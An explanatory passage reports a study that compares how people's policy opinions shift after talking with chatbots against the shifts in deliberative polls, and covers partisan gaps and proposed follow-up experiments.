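Hewitt and colleagues applied the test to 65 proposals from four American polls, on subjects including taxes, energy, voting and chatbots. They recruited 4,088 Americans and assigned each to one of six models. About three-quarters discussed policy with their model, and the rest discussed travel. Proposals that had gained support in the polls also tended to gain support after the policy conversations. This pattern did not appear among the people who discussed travel.

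This result is compatible with Aldahoul and colleagues' finding that uninstructed models did not persuade people. They measured whether people moved toward the model's own position, and people can learn something from a conversation and change their minds without moving toward that position.

The conversations did not reproduce every effect of the polls. The average gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points on a 0-to-10 scale in the polls, but did not clearly change after the conversations. One possible reason is that people who talk to a chatbot alone don't have to listen to another person who disagrees with them.

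Hewitt and colleagues advise against training models to score well on the comparison. A model could produce the same changes of opinion in very different ways, and some kinds of influence might be better than a deliberative poll. The standard also doesn't apply directly to personal advice, because no poll shows how people like Ana change their minds about a job after careful discussion. Researchers could create a comparison by having people discuss such a decision with several human advisers who disagree. For policy questions, they could repeat the existing experiment with models that know each participant's values. If the gap between Democrats and Republicans then grew, the models would probably be reinforcing people's views instead of informing them.
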